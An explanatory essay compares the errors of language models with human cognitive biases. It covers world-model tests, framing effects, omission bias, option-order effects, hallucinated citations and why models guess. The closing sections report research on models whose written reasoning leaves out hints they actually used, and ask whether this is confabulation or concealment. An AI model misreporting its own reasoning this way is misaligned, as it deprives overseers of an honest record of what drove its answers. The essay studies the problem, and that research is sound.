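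Some of the human participants may also have used an LLM, which would have made the two groups look alike. The researchers looked for a separate cluster of participants whose answers matched the models unusually well and found no sign of one.

### How close is the match?

The correlation of 0.89 is for the best match among many models, so it is higher than a typical model's would be. Gemma 4 12B also got only 61% of the questions right, ten points below the people. Studdiford and Lupyan found broadly the same pattern when they averaged across all 42 open models, so the resemblance is not limited to this model. But averaging within categories hides disagreements over single questions. In the second set, where only the object changed, the correlation between people and Gemma 4 12B across individual questions was 0.40, which accounts for about 16% of the variation. This weaker figure is more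 relevant to the skeptic's inference, which is about changes in irrelevant details.

The soup questions show a difference that the averages can hide. Most people asked about the outcome got it wrong, while nearly everyone asked about the cause got it right. Asking about the cause makes the question easier, since soup is unlikely to cool on a lit stove, but Gemma 3 27B still got both questions wrong.

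Some of the model's errors can be much stronger evidence of a limitation than others, because fewer people make them. If 69% of people miss the soup question, a model's wrong answer has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.69, or about 1.4, as evidence that the model lacks the relevant ability. Only about 6% of people thought the wine glass would break when Ali merely touched it, so that error has a ratio of up to about 16. Gemma 3 27B strongly preferred "breaks". It also preferred the answer that folding a sheet of paper leaves it in two pieces, a mistake that only 10% of people made. A skeptic could make a stronger case from this model's glass and paper errors than from its soup error.

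### Switching off parts of the models

A model might give human-like answers because it has a world model that sometimes fails, or because it is always matching patterns. To investigate, Studdiford and Lupyan examined the models' attention heads, which are arranged in layers, with many in each model, and carry information from one word to another in a transformer.

The researchers altered each scenario in two ways. Changing "north" to "south" changes the correct answer, while changing "painting" to "mountain" does not. They then ran the original scenario again, but replaced the activity of one head with the activity it had shown on an altered version. They measured the effect using the model's preference for the correct answer:

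preference = score for correct answer − score for wrong answer

effect of the head = preference on original − preference after the replacement

A head counted as content-sensitive if replacing its activity had a larger effect when the object had changed, and as abstraction-sensitive if the effect was larger when the relation had changed. The models had both kinds of head.

Studdiford and Lupyan then used ablation, which means switching off a component to see what depends on it. They set the output of chosen heads to zero, much as Lakretz and colleagues had switched off single units of their Italian network. When they switched off the most content-sensitive heads in Gemma 4 12B, the model's preferences quickly became less like people's answers. Switching off the most abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. The results went in the same direction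 across 15 open models.

This is better evidence than a similarity in scores. It suggests that these models resemble people because of the parts that respond to content, not because of a world model that occasionally fails. But the content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt later layers. Across the 15 models, switching them off also lowered accuracy more than switching off the others, so the models may have resembled people less partly because they were working badly in general. The randomly chosen heads control for how many heads were switched off, but not for which layers they were in.

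The labels also need some care, because a head that reacts to the word "north" may be responding only to that word, without representing the relation abstractly. Nobody ran the equivalent experiment on people, so the cause of the human errors is untested. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that both people and LLMs may have world models. They note that a person who says the painting is now to the south can stop, think again and see the mistake.

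### Stronger models made fewer human errors

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, got 90% and 87% of the everyday questions right, compared with 71% for people. The largest Gemma 4 model scored about the same as people. R1 and GPT-5.2 resembled people less than weaker models did because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

It is therefore hard to defend the claim that the approach cannot exceed human accuracy on these questions. R1 and GPT-5.2 are still neural networks trained on text, with further training in reasoning, so a skeptic would have to exclude that further training from "the approach" to save the claim. The models' errors might still come from a limit above human accuracy, but some of the official answers are doubtful, so it is hard to say what a perfect score would mean. The doubtful answers also mean that part of the models' advantage may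 come from guessing which answer the researchers had in mind.

The reply that people err too hardly applies to these two models, because they make fewer of the errors it was meant to excuse than people do. Learning from human text doesn't make those errors unavoidable either. However, R1 did have some of the same difficulties as people. It wrote longer reasoning on questions that more people got wrong, even within the same category. One plausible explanation is that R1 used the extra steps to overcome a first response that people acted on.

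It is unclear whether R1 and GPT-5.2 have better world models or are better at matching patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan favour the second explanation, at least in part. They suggest that further training taught the strongest models to form abstractions that suit the task, without making their representations more abstract overall. They could not test this because they used these models only through the developers' online services. But DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so a group with enough computing power could repeat the ablation on R1.

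### Do errors become more human as models improve?

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, seems to suggest the opposite. It tested whether the wrong answers of stronger models look more like human fallacies. It used a psychological theory that people treat a statement as raising a question with several possible answers. According to the theory, they then take the next piece of information as settling the question, and may discard the other answers too soon.

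One example is a card puzzle. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In earlier experiments, about 60% of people said yes. It doesn't follow, because John could have the queen and another player the jack while Sally also has a king.

Richardson and colleagues used a program to generate 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. They set the problems in invented situations, such as an alchemist studying strange substances, and asked 38 models what followed, if anything. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. In the more highly rated models, a larger share of the wrong answers were the predicted fallacies, though the correlation was modest (0.36). Reversing the order of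 the premises, which doesn't affect the logic but often affects people's answers, removed a significant number of the fallacies in most of the models.

The two findings do not conflict, because they measure different things. Studdiford and Lupyan compared which questions models and people got right, so a model that stops making human errors becomes less like people. Richardson and colleagues looked only at wrong answers and calculated

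fallacy rate = predicted fallacies / all wrong answers

A model could make fewer human-like errors than its predecessors even if a larger share of its errors were human-like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak model gets 60 problems out of 100 wrong and 15 of its errors are predicted fallacies, while a stronger model gets 10 wrong and 5 are predicted fallacies. The share of errors that are predicted fallacies doubles from 25% to 50%, although their number falls from 15 to 5.

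The invented numbers show only that the findings are compatible. In the actual study, the more highly rated models were no more accurate on these problems than the others, and the total number of fallacies showed no clear trend. The two studies also used "human-like" differently. Studdiford and Lupyan had real people's answers to the same questions, whereas Richardson and colleagues relied on a theory's predictions of what people would say. If the theory is wrong about some of the generated problems, the fallacies on those problems are not human errors.

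The best model got 91.7% of the problems right, although the average was 40.6%, so current training could already produce a model that solved most of them. This counts against a fundamental limitation of that training, which Richardson and colleagues mention as one possible explanation for the lack of improvement in accuracy. The models dated from early 2025 or before, few were reasoning models, and the researchers limited those to 2,400 tokens (short pieces of text) of thinking per problem. One reasoning model, o1-mini, seems to have committed hardly any of the predicted fallacies. Reversing the premises eliminated half of them, but the test statistic is so small (z = 0.58) that it fits a drop from two fallacies to one. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, fit a drop from 25 to 8.

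The causes that Song and colleagues give for human-like biases are also less permanent than the word "fundamental" suggests. The first is that LLMs learn biases from human writing, and the second is that developers train them to please human raters, who have biases of their own. Developers can change both while keeping the same basic approach. The third is the design of the transformer, but their example is sensitivity to the order of information, which is a different bias from the content effects discussed here.

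## Framing effects and other biases of judgment

Unlike a question of fact, a choice between a sure loss and a gamble depends on what the person choosing wants. Researchers can still test whether such choices are consistent by describing the same options in two ways. If the description alone changes the choice, psychologists call this a framing effect. A skeptic can argue that an LLM whose advice changes in this way is reacting to words and has no settled judgment about the options, but people's choices change too, and the best-known evidence of this is more than forty years old.

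### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked university students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between two programmes described by the number of people who would be saved, and another group chose between the same programmes described by the number who would die.

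| Wording | Sure option | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people are saved | 72% | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people die | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% |

Under both wordings, the sure option leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead, and the gamble saves 200 on average. Either choice is defensible, but anyone who prefers the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other has ranked the same two programmes in opposite orders. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment could not show that any individual was inconsistent. But if the groups were otherwise alike, the 50-point difference means at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording.

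Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life or dollar matters less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the size of a gain or loss grows with the square root of the number of lives saved or lost. Saving 200 people for certain is then a gain of √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so the sure option seems better. When the outcomes are counted as deaths, the sure option is a loss of √400, or 20, and the gamble is a loss of two thirds of √600, or about 16.3, so the gamble seems less bad.

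Some critics deny that framing effects are mistakes, because the wording can carry information. "200 people are saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, and a reader who takes it to mean "at least 200" has a good reason to choose that option. Wording can also hint at the speaker's opinion, since a surgeon who quotes the survival rate rather than the death rate probably thinks well of the operation. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more broadly that people's biases serve them well in many circumstances and that a bias should be judged by how well it performs in the world.

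That defence does not cover another of Tversky and Kahneman's findings. They asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives the same chances of winning $250 or losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When the researchers showed another 86 people the combined outcomes, all of them chose the better pair. So people can recognise the better pair, but they often don't do the addition needed to identify it.

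A model that switches on the disease problem is therefore doing what many people do. If at least half of people would switch, the model's switch has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.5, or 2, as evidence that it can't choose consistently. The disease problem may exaggerate how easily people are swayed, though. *CogBias* (2026) describes the effects in the wider human literature as moderate. If only a fifth of people switched on a given question, the ratio could be as high as 5.

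### The same test on models

In 2023, Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 short stories from cognitive psychology and found a framing effect. That year, Hagendorff and colleagues tested models on semantic illusions, such as the Moses question, and on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Models began to make such errors as they grew larger, but ChatGPT mostly avoided them. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi reported in 2024 that models' errors on such tasks were highly inconsistent and mostly unlike human biases. Newer models have since replaced all those tested in these studies.

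A model may have copied a bias from human writing, may show a human bias more strongly than people do, or may react to something that people ignore. The reply that people make mistakes too is strongest for a copied bias. If people reason well in general despite the bias, a model that learned it from them could too, and developers could try to train the bias away.

Framing effects recently measured in models are often too large to dismiss as weak imitation of human writing. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested models that answered without written-out reasoning, using scenarios about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each model answered the gain and loss versions of each scenario 30 times. All six models chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, with gaps ranging from 27 percentage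 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 79 points (Llama 4 Maverick). Four of the six gaps were larger than the 50-point gap Tversky and Kahneman found in people in 1981.

Those figures do not prove that models are more easily swayed than people. Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students, whose decisions differed by 19 points between gain and loss wording when they had read little or no extra information. But the students always saw the gain questions first, and the loss questions covered other topics, so the researchers declined to compare the sizes of the gaps. The models' gaps also depended on the exact wording. Paraphrases that kept the same numbers and frame changed one model's gap by 50 points.

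The best comparison with people is *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which gave the same choices between gambles to 20 models and 360 Americans. Gain or loss framing barely affected reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff. Framing affected models built for conversation considerably more than it affected people. Comparisons between pairs of open models that differed mainly in their later training suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference.

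Their measure of consistency needs some care. If *p* is the share of answers that choose a particular option, they calculated

frame consistency = 1 − average of |*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))|

The score is highest when a model that chooses an option in the gain version rejects it in the loss version. This makes sense if the loss version turns every win into an equal loss, as the formula seems to assume. But a cautious person might choose the safer option both times and score badly without contradicting themselves, so a low score need not mean the inconsistency seen in the disease problem. Also, if half of the 360 people chose each option in both versions, the group's score would be perfect however inconsistent its members were. The contrast between the two kinds of model is more reliable than the finding that people are more consistent than conversational models.

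Reasoning models also show framing effects when the question is less like arithmetic. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios in which someone asks whether to take a step such as starting a treatment, making an investment or pursuing a legal claim. One version gave the chance of success, for example 60%, and the other gave the matching 40% chance of failure. Seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Their answers changed with the wording in 32% of cases overall, and in 33% for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers repeated the same wording to three of the models, answers differed only 7% of the time, so chance explains little of the effect.

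Almost all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and fewer than 1% of cases switched between "yes" and "no". In the most common change, a model was uncertain when told the chance of success but advised against the step when told the chance of failure. A human adviser might do the same, reasonably guessing that a client who mentions failure is worried about it. Zhang and colleagues did not give people the same decisions, so their study provides no human error baseline.

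They tried two remedies on the three models. Rewriting the question to state both probabilities in a common form cut the rate of changed answers from 34% to 7%. This is less impressive than it looks, because the rewriting removes most of the difference between the two versions, so the models only have to answer nearly the same question the same way twice. The other remedy kept the original wording but told the models to work out both probabilities and base their advice on them, which cut the rate only to 23%. Every model can subtract 40 from 100, so the remaining changes come from how the models use the numbers, though some may also reflect the hint in the wording.

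Song and colleagues class framing effects among the fundamental failures of LLMs and warn that biases removed in one context often return in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fit that warning, since its answers were consistent across framings for gambles but not for advice. But a failure that training removes from one kind of question and leaves in another looks more like incomplete training than a fundamental limit. None of these tests includes the newest models, so it is unclear how much the effect has shrunk since.

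### Models that prefer to say "no"

In moral dilemmas, people show omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even where acting would do more good, and language models have shown it more strongly. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2024), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several LLMs. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Newer models have since replaced all four. Where following a moral rule conflicted with producing the best result, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did.

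Some of that apparent preference could have been a habit of answering "no", because "no" usually means not acting. 404 Media gave the example of someone on an important call whose roommate needs help. A model that favours "no" would recommend staying on the call if asked whether to leave and help, but recommend leaving if asked whether to stay.

Using both wordings separates the two biases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model favours helping in 20% of its answers when helping means "yes" and in 60% when helping means "no". Comparing the average, 40%, with the human average measures omission bias. The 40-point difference between the two figures is due to the wording alone.

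Cheung and colleagues compared 474 people with the models on logically equivalent versions of the same dilemmas. The models again showed a stronger omission bias than people did, and most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People did not lean towards "no". The wording influenced their answers somewhat, as Dolan reports, but far less than it influenced the models'. A further study with 491 people, based on everyday conflicts posted on Reddit, found the same two biases in the models.

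Models may even be biased in the opposite direction from people. Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the same tendency in models and instead found a bias towards answering "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Rewording a neutral choice between A and B as a yes-or-no question in English raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

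People also show omission bias, a tendency to favour inaction, and they can still reason about morality, so the bias alone does not show that a model cannot. However, the human bias does not excuse the stronger omission bias in models, and it has no bearing on their lean towards answering "no", which people lack. When a model's recommendation changes depending on which option is called "yes", this is strong evidence that it lacked a stable judgment on that question, because people so rarely reverse their answers this way.

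Cheung and colleagues' last study suggests that such a judgment is possible. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained only to predict text had neither bias, while the version trained further as a chatbot had both. That comparison alone proves little, because a base model that answered erratically might also show no consistent bias. But the third version, Centaur, was trained further on data from psychology experiments, and it showed neither bias. The chatbot training therefore seems to have caused the biases, and different training avoided them. So Llama's omission bias was probably not copied from human writing, although people have the same bias.

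### The order of the options

The order of the options can slightly shift people's survey answers, but early chatbots could be far more sensitive to it. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* describes 1,030 runs in which GPT-3.5 stated its political orientation. It called itself strongly conservative 99.6% of the time, but when the researchers reversed the order of the options, it called itself strongly liberal 99.3% of the time. In both cases it nearly always picked the last option. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could also change a model's moral judgments, and concluded that earlier claims about those judgments did not hold up.

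Average scores can hide this kind of failure. A model that always picks the last of two options will get half the questions right if the correct answers are split evenly between the two positions, but it will never answer the same question correctly in both orders. *FramingQA* (2026) reports that open models with moderate average accuracy on law, medicine and finance questions had almost no consistency when the framing or phrasing changed.

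Comparison with human error cannot excuse a model that behaves like this, and the cause may be permanent. Song and colleagues point out that transformers normally use causal masking, which lets each word draw only on the words before it. The model therefore processes the first option without any information from the second, regardless of its training data. If that design made order effects unavoidable, more training could not remove them.

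But Ge and colleagues found that the order of the gambles strongly affected conversational models and had almost no effect on reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1, one of the reasoning models that was barely affected, is a transformer with causal masking. One likely explanation is that a reasoning model writes about both options before it answers, so its answer can draw on a comparison written after both have appeared. This design may create a tendency to favour one position, but training was enough to overcome it on these questions. The result might not carry over to moral advice, where no calculation settles the answer.

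### Could the models be remembering the puzzle?

The disease problem and the bat-and-ball puzzle appear in many textbooks and articles, often with the typical human answer beside them. A model could reproduce the human bias because its training data described the experiment, and a later model could avoid the bias because its training data explained the mistake. In that case, neither the error nor its disappearance would reveal much about how the model handles a new choice. This seriously weakens the evidence for ChatGPT's improvement wherever the tests used well-known puzzles.

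When Chandramouli and Gernand let GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o read up to four extra facts about the options, both models chose the safe option at least 96.7% of the time in every scenario except the outbreak described by 400 certain deaths, where the rates were 73% and 66%. That scenario is the closest to the famous problem, which may explain the lower rates. But it is also the only one that mentions certain deaths, and the researchers did not test which of the two mattered.

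Recall of the puzzle cannot easily explain all the results, because without the extra facts every model also showed a gap in the other scenarios. However, those scenarios are not fully independent of the original, since they all involve 600 units and a safe option that keeps 200. Ge and colleagues wrote new gambles to reduce the risk of recall, and Zhang and colleagues used new situations with several different probabilities. Memory of one experiment is therefore a weaker explanation for the framing effects in these two studies and for the steadiness of Ge's reasoning models.

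A direct test for recall is to change a familiar puzzle so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1, the ball costs 10 cents. A model that answers 5 cents has reproduced the solution to the original puzzle, in which the bat costs $1 more than the ball.

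## Confabulation: invented facts, sources and reasons

LLMs make things up, such as a stranger's birthday or the title of a paper that nobody wrote. Developers call this hallucination. The nearest human equivalent is confabulation, in which a person fills a gap in their knowledge with something false without meaning to deceive anyone. People confabulate about facts and about the reasons for their own behaviour.

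At Anthropic's developer conference in May 2025, Dario Amodei said he suspected that AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways". TechCrunch reported the remark, and Business Today repeated it in *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025). According to TechCrunch, Amodei was arguing that hallucination is not an obstacle to AGI. He said that critics keep looking for hard limits on AI and that there are none. He also pointed out that broadcasters and politicians make mistakes all the time, but granted that it might be a problem that models state falsehoods so confidently.

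His argument is an existence proof, so it does not depend on models hallucinating less than people. The rates do matter for judging how strongly a model's fabrications suggest that it lacks something people have.

Supporting the claim about rates would require asking people and models the same open questions, letting either both or neither look things up, allowing both to say "I don't know", and counting the confident falsehoods. The result could depend on the choice of questions. A model would probably beat most people on a quiz about capital cities. But when Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. Almost anyone asked the same question would have said they didn't know.

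No published study seems to have made this comparison. TechCrunch noted that most hallucination tests compare models with one another. Business Today mentioned internal tests in which Claude 3.5 beat people on factual quizzes, but it named no study, and a quiz score does not measure how often the people were confidently wrong. Amodei's claim is therefore a guess, as his own wording suggests. Researchers have, however, counted the errors that both people and models make in references to published work.

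### Misreported sources and invented ones

Two court cases show that AI can invent a source or give the wrong details for a real one. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. In 2025, Anthropic's own lawyers apologised for a false citation in a lawsuit brought by music publishers. The cited article existed, but the lawyers had used Claude to format the reference, and it had supplied the wrong title and authors.

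People often misreport real sources. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 studies that checked claims in medical papers against the works cited for them. They estimated that 25.4% of all claims misrepresented the source, including 11.9% that did so seriously. In one serious case, authors made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned it.

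The same researchers later put the total at 16.9% and serious errors at 8.0%, based on 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations (Baethge and Jergas, 2025, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*). The total was lower because they adjusted for studies that had counted errors per reference, although a paper may cite one reference several times. With this adjustment, the original 28 studies gave 17.0%. The researchers found no improvement since the 1980s.

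Authors seem to invent sources far less often. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Before LLMs were widely used, a small, steady share had no match, and a manual check traced these mostly to formatting errors and works missing from the databases. The share rose sharply from 2023. By August 2025, the increase over the earlier level ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology preprints) to 1.91% on SSRN (social science). The earlier level could include some references invented by people at a steady rate, but that rate would have to be small.

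A second audit found a similar rise but much lower numbers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023, and one in 277 did so in the first seven weeks of 2026. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that this audit checked only references with an identifier from PubMed, a medical database. This excluded 23% of references, and an invented paper is less likely than a real one to have an identifier.

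Models invent references much more often when users ask for references. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews on mental disorders. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models without web search. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) asked the model about orthopaedic treatment with web search available. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten systems that could search.

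| Study | Systems | What counted as invented | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o, June 2025 | No identifiable source | 19.9% |
| Naser | Ten models without search | No close match in three databases | 11.4% to 56.8% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, early 2026, search available | Nonexistent, or not in PubMed | 7.1% |
| Rao and colleagues | Ten systems with search | Dead web address with no archived copy | 3% to 13% |

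These rates are lower than the 55% that Walters and Wilder found for GPT-3.5 in 2023, except at the top of Naser's range. Progress has been uneven. In Naser's test, the rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 45.3% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.4% (GPT-5-mini), while the rate for Anthropic's rose from 48.8% (Haiku 3.5) to 56.8% (Haiku 4.5). His figures are somewhat too high, because about a tenth of the references in a sample classified as invented turned out to exist. None of the four studies tested the newest models.

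Models also get details of real references wrong. Only 49% of ChatGPT-5's were correct in every detail that Bernstein and colleagues checked, including page numbers and PubMed identifiers. This figure isn't comparable to the 16.9% for human authors, which concerns whether a source supports the claim. Bernstein's group did not test that, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT-5 misrepresents its sources more than doctors do.

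The conditions also differ, because human authors can consult databases and have months to check their references. A researcher listing twenty references from memory, with page numbers, would make many mistakes, but would probably leave gaps rather than invent plausible titles. Nobody appears to have tested this. The systems with search are the fairer comparison, and they still invented sources far more often than human authors seem to.

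### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, a base model learns to predict text. They compare producing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, and prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudging validity) − (valid answers / possible errors) − δ

The misjudgement rate is for a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The middle term is tiny for a question about a birthday, which has two acceptable replies (the date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the probabilities a model assigns to outcomes and how often they occur. Ordinary training on text pushes δ towards zero, so a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must state some that are false.

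Whether a model can tell true statements from false ones depends on the kind of fact. Its spelling improves with more training text because spelling follows patterns, but it can learn a birthday only if the training text contains it. Kalai and colleagues use a method of Turing's that takes the share of items appearing only once in a sample and estimates from it how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The results of Linardon and colleagues fit this account. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression but 28% and 29% on two less-studied disorders.

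For a well-calibrated base model, this is close to proof of a fundamental limitation. But the theorem allows a model to avoid this limitation by departing from the probabilities in its training text, for example by saying "I don't know" much more often than people write it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it uses only a list of answers and a calculator and declines everything else. This refutes the claim that every language model must hallucinate, but such a program is hardly useful. They also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

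The second stage is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Here Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers compete on. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect

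*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This is more than zero, the score for declining, only when *p* is greater than *t*.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone. But with *t* at 0.5, where a correct answer earns a point and an error loses one, the older model scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4.

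The newer model makes far fewer false statements, so developers can reduce the problem within the same approach. But a model that declined every question would have scored zero, which is higher than either model scored. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was wrong 54% of the time (26 out of 48), so it had learned to decline more often but was still poor at picking which questions to decline. Changing the scoring rewards a model for using whatever ability it has to recognize what it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues did not test how much this would improve a widely used assistant.

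Some models do have such a sense. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found activity that made the model decline questions by default, and other activity that switched this off when it recognised a name. When the researchers artificially turned on the recognition for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model said he was a chess player. The same error could occur without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he had not written, apparently because his name was familiar but his papers were not. People make a similar mistake when they take familiarity with a topic for knowledge of it.

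### The reasons people give

People are often wrong about why they did something. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings in a row was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the far-right pair and only 12% the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

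Most of those denials may have been correct. If position had no effect, each pair would have attracted about 25% of the shoppers, and swaying only about a fifth of them would have been enough to produce the actual choices. The experiment shows that some people were wrong about their reasons, but not which ones. Nisbett and Wilson also had evidence that people work out their reasons from general ideas about behaviour. In several studies, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants.

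In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found that people can give reasons for choices they did not make. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In 3 of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those who later said they had suspected something. Some explained their choice by a feature that only the woman they had rejected had, such as earrings. Explanations of swapped photographs were about as specific and certain as explanations of real choices. Of those who had noticed nothing, more than four in five believed that they would notice such a swap.

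The cause of the error is clearest in patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. Each half then sees only one side of the visual field, and usually only the left half can speak. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left half of one such patient's brain and a snow scene to the right half. They asked him to point to related pictures, and he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the chicken went with the claw, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half of his brain had not seen the snow, yet he gave this reason rather than saying he didn't know why he had picked the shovel. Such patients are too few to give a useful error rate, and their brains are unusual, but the case matters because the experimenters knew exactly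 what information the speaking half lacked.

### The reasons models give

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned to explain addition from human explanations, but learned to add by predicting correct sums. The researchers checked their account by altering the model's internal activity and watching the answer change, although they said their methods gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

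A reasoning model's written steps could be an honest record even if an explanation it gives afterwards is wrong. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates at first, but they soon levelled off.

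People did no better in the experiments above. No shopper named position as a reason, and participants detected at most 26% of the swaps. But this comparison makes the models look better than they should, because the hint was in plain view in the question, whereas the shoppers had no reason to think about the order of the stockings. A student who copied an answer from a professor's note and then wrote a different justification would know what had happened, and we would call it cheating. It is unclear whether the model's omission is more like confabulation or concealment, since nobody knows whether the model registers the hint as its reason.

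Later work found conditions in which models more often disclose the hints they use. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made the hints so complicated that a model could not use them without working through them in writing. The models' written reasoning then nearly always showed that they had used the hint. Written reasoning may therefore be a good record of steps that a model needs to write down, but a poor record of influences that it can act on without writing anything.

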